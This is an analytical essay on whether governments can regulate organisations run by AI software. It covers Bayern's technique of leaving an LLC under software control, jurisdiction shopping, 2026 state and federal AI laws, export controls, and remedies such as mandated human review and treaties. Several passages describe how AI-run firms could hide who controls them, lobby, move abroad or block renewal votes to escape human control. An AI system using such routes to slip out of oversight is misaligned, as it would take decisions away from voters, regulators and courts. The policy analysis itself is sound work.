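Shareholders who cannot outvote a company's founders can still vote for a government that will regulate the company. Governments charter businesses, enforce their contracts and can send the police to a data centre. But an AI-directed organisation could act faster than a regulator, spend money on politics, hide who controls it or move to a friendlier jurisdiction. In time, governments might also depend on its work too much to stop it.

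### A company without owners

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allowed software to control a company. Banks open accounts only for people and organisations, but a program can hold and spend bitcoins by itself, so the software behind a network of vending machines could keep what it earned. It would also need a legal identity to rent premises or sue a supplier. Bayern proposed giving it one through a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

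Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the procedure in four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers the software and its equipment to the company.
4. She gives up her membership, and nobody replaces her.

The software never becomes a legal person, but it controls one that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. It need not be very intelligent. A program that resells computing power would be enough if the founder had also hired a lawyer to answer lawsuits, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses it.

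Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, objected to the last step. He expected courts to rule that an LLC cannot continue after its only member leaves. Bayern replied that single-member companies had once looked like a loophole too, and he suggested ways around the objection. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. Or she could keep thousands of human members under an agreement that required them to be unanimous to change anything.

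Scherer may be right about what a judge would do, but a judge can rule only if somebody brings a case. A company that paid its bills and taxes would give creditors and officials little reason to ask who was in charge. Bayern accepts, however, that the state could still regulate it or try to dissolve it like any other LLC.

### Why a ban might fail

Bayern had written that legislatures could easily change the law if they disliked his idea. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, disagreed. An American company can register in any state and do business in the others, and the law of the state where it registers governs who may run it. States earn fees from registration, so they compete to offer the rules that founders want. If 49 states required human managers, founders who did not want any would register in the fiftieth. Bayern (2019) came closer to this view, writing that only a fundamental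 overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous entities.

LoPucki expected such companies to prosper first in crime, because software cannot be imprisoned. He thought that to stop them, governments would have to regulate the programming of advanced AI, forbid software to control companies, make every company reveal its real owners, and trace international payments as they happened.

LoPucki had good reason to think the third would be hard. Researchers led by J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. In a small test, LoPucki filed a Delaware corporation's annual report without naming a director, although the law requires the report to name one and directors must be human. The state accepted his payment and continued to list the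 corporation as in good standing.

Later events partly support his pessimism. He cited an estimate that a bill requiring companies to disclose their owners had a 1% chance of passing Congress. Congress did pass such a law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which undid most of the reform.

LoPucki's claim that nobody could hold these companies responsible in any meaningful way is too strong. A fine hurts any organisation that needs money to keep running, which is why *How to Count AIs* predicts that AI systems that control a company's resources will respond to the threat of liability. His argument about competition between states applies mainly to company law. Delaware decides who may be a director of a Delaware corporation, but that corporation must still follow California's rules on how it treats workers in California.

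### American law in 2026

By 2026 several states were writing laws about AI's legal status, and they disagreed about what it should be.

| State | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | AI cannot be a legal person | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Oklahoma | AI cannot be a legal person | House voted for it 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | AI cannot be a legal person, own property or be an officer, director or manager | Bill pending in June 2026 |
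| Missouri | AI cannot be a legal person, officer, director or manager | Bill pending in June 2026 |
| Delaware (corporations) | Directors must be human | In force |
| Delaware (proposed new company form) | An AI agent may manage the company in a supervised trial | Draft in November 2026 |
| California | Employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker | Signed in September 2026 |

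Laws that deny AI legal personhood do little to stop Bayern's technique, since his software uses the legal personhood of a company. The bills before the Ohio General Assembly and the Missouri Senate would be more effective because they also bar AI from management. Ohio's bill would also stop AI from owning property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). But a founder could avoid the management rule by registering the company elsewhere, as LoPucki predicted.

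The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the personhood laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new scientific evidence. It suggests that legislatures should have to renew such laws after about ten years. That is sensible if the question is whether AI is conscious, but it has a drawback if the laws are meant to defend human institutions. AI-run firms would have a fixed deadline for their lobbying, and they could make a law lapse by blocking the renewal vote.

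Delaware is considering the opposite approach. Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" and let such companies operate in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under state supervision. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* explains that the company could hold property, take on obligations and go to court at its agent's direction. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, adds that a contract would bind the company only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. Each company would have a single member, either a person or another company. If the final law let one AI company be the member of another, Bayern's pair of companies that own each other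 might become possible in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered.

John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, defend the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that a legal form would make an AI agent's conduct traceable and give injured people somebody to sue. This is an advantage over an anonymous LLC that software already controls. But according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the proposal, and it sells compliance software that such companies might need.

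The plan also shows states competing with each other. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote that a state should let people form companies with an AI agent, and Delaware's governor replied "On it!", Spotlight Delaware reports. The state's announcement, published by Delaware News, quotes a senator saying the sandbox will put Delaware "ahead of other states".

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, found that the draft bill would exempt many of the companies' records from Delaware's freedom of information law. Nobody outside the state government could then check how often people had to intervene, so the experiment would lose much of its value. The bill had not reached the General Assembly by mid-November, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Congress could also stop states from competing in this way. TechSpot's *Congress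 is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the governor on 26 October to ask for documents.

California regulates decisions to discipline or dismiss workers, rather than a type of company. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that if an employer relies mainly on software to make such a decision, a person must corroborate the result and the employer must notify the worker. AI managers can still do a good deal under this rule. People reviewed the dismissal that Luna recommended at Andon Market, which is roughly what the law now requires.

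*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) lists other laws in the same package. Lawyers may not hand core work such as drafting briefs to AI, and doctors keep the right to use their own judgement when an AI tool advises them. Employers must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff.

### Does suppression keep old institutions alive?

The forum post *The Market Singularity* argues for yielding early, which would make much of this a mistake. It claims that less efficient institutions can stay in power only by successfully repressing new ones, and that repression too weak to work leads to revolution.

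The "only" is wrong for many businesses, since unproductive factories often survive for years even in open markets. It is also unclear what efficiency means for a court or a parliament. People may want a human jury even if software could reach a verdict in a second. Every state suppresses private rivals to its criminal courts, and hardly anyone considers this a sign of weakness.

Whether weak repression makes the eventual change worse depends on how much the gap between old and new institutions grows in the meantime. Suppose a country bans AI-run firms, while such firms abroad become 3% more productive each year. If the country's own firms do not improve, foreign firms will be 16% more productive after five years and 81% more productive after 20. If the ban then collapses, few of the protected firms will survive. But if human managers are allowed to take advice from AI, and this makes their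 firms 2% more productive each year, the gap after 20 years is only 22%.

Most American states once restricted bank branches, which protected thousands of small local banks. States relaxed these rules from the 1970s, and Congress allowed branches across state lines in 1994. There was no rebellion as the number of commercial banks fell from over 14,000 in the mid-1980s to under 5,000 in 2020, mostly through mergers that paid the owners of the smaller banks.

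Japan's rulers severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, the shogun's government fell in 1868, and the samurai soon lost their privileges. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that the world's most skilled swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Unlike the banks' competitors, which were subject to the same legislature as the banks, Japan's competitors were armed and had developed abroad, beyond the shogun's control.

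A national ban on AI-run firms would be more like Japan's policy if other large countries let such firms grow. An international limit on what AI may decide would be closer to the banking rules, because nobody could build a large lead outside it.

Governments can also respond with reform rather than repressing or yielding. Carvalho describes how industrialisation caused political upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and how the advanced economies responded with pensions, unemployment insurance and public education, which changed who benefited from industry without dismantling it. But workers had a lot of bargaining power at the time, and Carvalho, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that automation would remove it.

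### What governments did in 2026

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events as licensing in practice.

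The withdrawal is strong evidence that a government can take a leading AI system off the market if the developer is a company with a known address, human managers and a lot to lose. LoPucki's anonymous companies would have none of these, but they would probably still have to rent computers, and a government could cut off the supply.

The export controls were not meant to prevent the loss of human control over business, and the government has told the public little about how it uses its new influence. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not explain how the AI testing framework worked. Similarly, in Carvalho's scenario, governments under pressure from foreign rivals give AI companies a separate legal regime to speed up their growth, and the largest companies then become partners of the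 security services. The state keeps some control over the companies, but voters lose much of their control over both.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public. It covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. A Chinese AI system could therefore still run a business in another country from a server in China.

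The United States went further by restricting access to computing power. From 19 November it required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centres are in other countries. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Few companies can make such chips, so a government that controls the supply can slow down even an organisation outside its borders. Both governments have used these powers mainly against each other, and neither has used them to keep people in charge of companies.

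### Lobbying and the competition for investment

Companies can also try to influence the government. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter regulation.

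The industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and groups that favoured safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). Transformer also judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of the industry's candidates might have lost however much it spent. The result shows that money did not guarantee success in a year when voters were worried about AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of quiet lobbying over the details of a law.

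All this money came from people and human-run companies. LoPucki pointed out that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, and that some donors hide behind layers of other organisations. An algorithmic entity could presumably do the same, so if a legislature waited to act until such companies were rich, they might oppose its bill.

State governments resisted pressure from Washington as well as from the industry. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes a presidential order of December 2025 that called for an end to separate state rules on AI. Illinois still passed a law that requires large AI companies to draw up plans to reduce risks and pay for annual independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports. Governor Pritzker said many people in Washington were "captive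 to special interests", according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. California signed its laws soon after President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*), though a moral agreement carries no penalty for a company that breaks it.

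Countries also compete to attract AI. The European Union plans seven large computing centers at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (November 2026). The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%.

This could become the race in version 1c of the production web, where countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies. The danger comes before construction, when an investor can still ask for exemptions as a condition of choosing the site. Once a data centre is built, it is hard to move, and the host government gains taxes and the ability to switch it off. Competing for data centres therefore need not weaken a country in the way that competing for company registrations might.

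### Decisions that governments give to AI

A government that defends human decision-making in business may also be handing some of its own decisions to AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for the system.

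Most official automation is much less visible and concerns routine cases. A German authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. An ordinary tax assessment can qualify, but a decision about whether someone deserves an exception cannot. With some exceptions, European data protection law also gives people a right to avoid having software alone make decisions that seriously affect them.

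Simple software can do a lot of harm within such limits. From 2015 Australia looked for overpaid welfare benefits with an automated method that spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. This produced false debts for many people whose earnings had varied. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people before it conceded in 2019, when a recipient challenged the scheme in court. It later repaid the money. People and courts could correct the error, but it took them four years, and the software was far simpler than a modern AI system.

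Utah's laws deny AI legal personhood, but in October 2026 the state began a trial in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system thus moves from giving advice to making decisions without becoming a legal person, and the limits on what it may prescribe protect patients more than its legal status does.

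In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warned that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and might fail against officials with large AI workforces. She favoured giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI systems, so that the executive would not be the only branch with them. This would help a parliament to question a ministry's decisions. But if members of parliament could not follow the analysis, much of the argument between the branches of government would take place between AI systems.

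### Remedies and how competition could undo them

**Human decision-makers.** A law that requires a person to make or approve important decisions would stop established firms from handing control to AI to keep up with their rivals. But firms can compete by making the approval meaningless. A manager who has to approve 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. A firm with ten managers could give each decision eight minutes, but it would pay ten salaries and lose business to firms with one.

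The law therefore has to regulate how well the review is done, as well as whether it happens. Rules on lorry drivers' hours are a useful model. The driver's rest is expensive, but every haulier on the same roads has to allow it, and a device in the cab records whether the driver took it. Regulators could similarly set a minimum review time for large contracts and test reviewers by planting mistakes for them to find. Foreign firms selling in the country would have to follow the same rules, or they would gain an advantage by ignoring them.

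Carvalho considers competition policy critical because a few AI companies could come to control much of the world's capacity for intellectual work. They could then punish a country or business by cutting off its access, much as workers can stop an economy by going on strike. Breaking up these companies, or stopping them from buying firms in other industries, would prevent them from turning economic power into political power.

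More competition between firms would not stop people from handing decisions to AI, and it could speed this up. A firm with ten aggressive rivals has more reason to cut out slow human approval than a monopoly does. Competition law can also prevent firms from agreeing to slow down. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A narrow exemption for agreements on human oversight would help, if a public authority checked that firms were not using it to fix prices.

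Taxes on AI profits would let people who lose their wages keep an income, because the government could pass the proceeds on to everyone. *The Market Singularity* argues that this is unlikely to work. It predicts that redistribution would take little from AI systems and more from the richest people, to pay for services sold by politically influential AI systems. This could happen if AI systems can move their profits to avoid tax and the richest people cannot.

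A government can make tax avoidance harder by taxing something that stays in the country, such as electricity, land or sales to local customers. If a company sells $1 billion of services in a country but records its profits elsewhere, a local tax on profits raises nothing, while a 3% tax on sales raises $30 million. But taxing sales may start a dispute with the countries where the companies are based. After France introduced such a tax on large digital companies in 2019, the United States threatened tariffs on French goods.

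In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give each citizen a few shares in automated companies. This would protect people who have no capital to invest, but it would not necessarily give them any control over the companies. Norway's state fund, for example, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of the country's citizens, but it runs none of the companies.

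New firms could also reduce a public fund's share of the industry. Suppose the fund acquires 20% of every AI-run firm that exists today. If new firms make up half of the industry in 20 years, and the fund has bought no shares in them, its stake in the industry will have fallen to 10%. The government could require each new firm to contribute shares when it registers, but founders might then register elsewhere.

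A "golden share", a single share with a veto over certain decisions, addresses control more directly. Britain has used such shares to prevent foreign takeovers of defence companies. A government could use one to stop a bank or power company from removing people from its most important decisions. This would block the step at which owners keep their income but lose their power, at least while officials were willing to use the veto. Firms without a golden share would have more freedom, so the government would need to cover every large firm in an industry, including foreign ones.

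Agreements between states would stop countries from loosening their laws in response to one another, and would make the other remedies much harder to escape. Few such agreements existed by late 2026. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. That month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

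A country that stays outside an agreement can draw investment away from those that keep it, and a member can cheat. The global minimum tax on large companies, which more than 130 countries accepted in 2021, partly solves this problem. If a company makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at only 5%, other countries can collect the €10 million needed to reach the 15% minimum, so the low-tax country loses revenue without attracting companies. A treaty on human oversight could work the same way if its members refused to let a company sell to their citizens, or buy advanced chips from their manufacturers, unless it followed the rules everywhere. The company's place of registration would then matter much less, which would remove most of the competition that LoPucki thought would defeat a ban.

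The minimum tax also shows how such a treaty could fail. In January 2026, after the United States threatened to retaliate, the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. Small countries cannot profitably undercut the rules, but a country with enough customers, chips and military power can still demand an exemption. A treaty on AI-directed organisations would therefore depend mostly on the United States and China, the two countries whose companies would gain most from an exemption.
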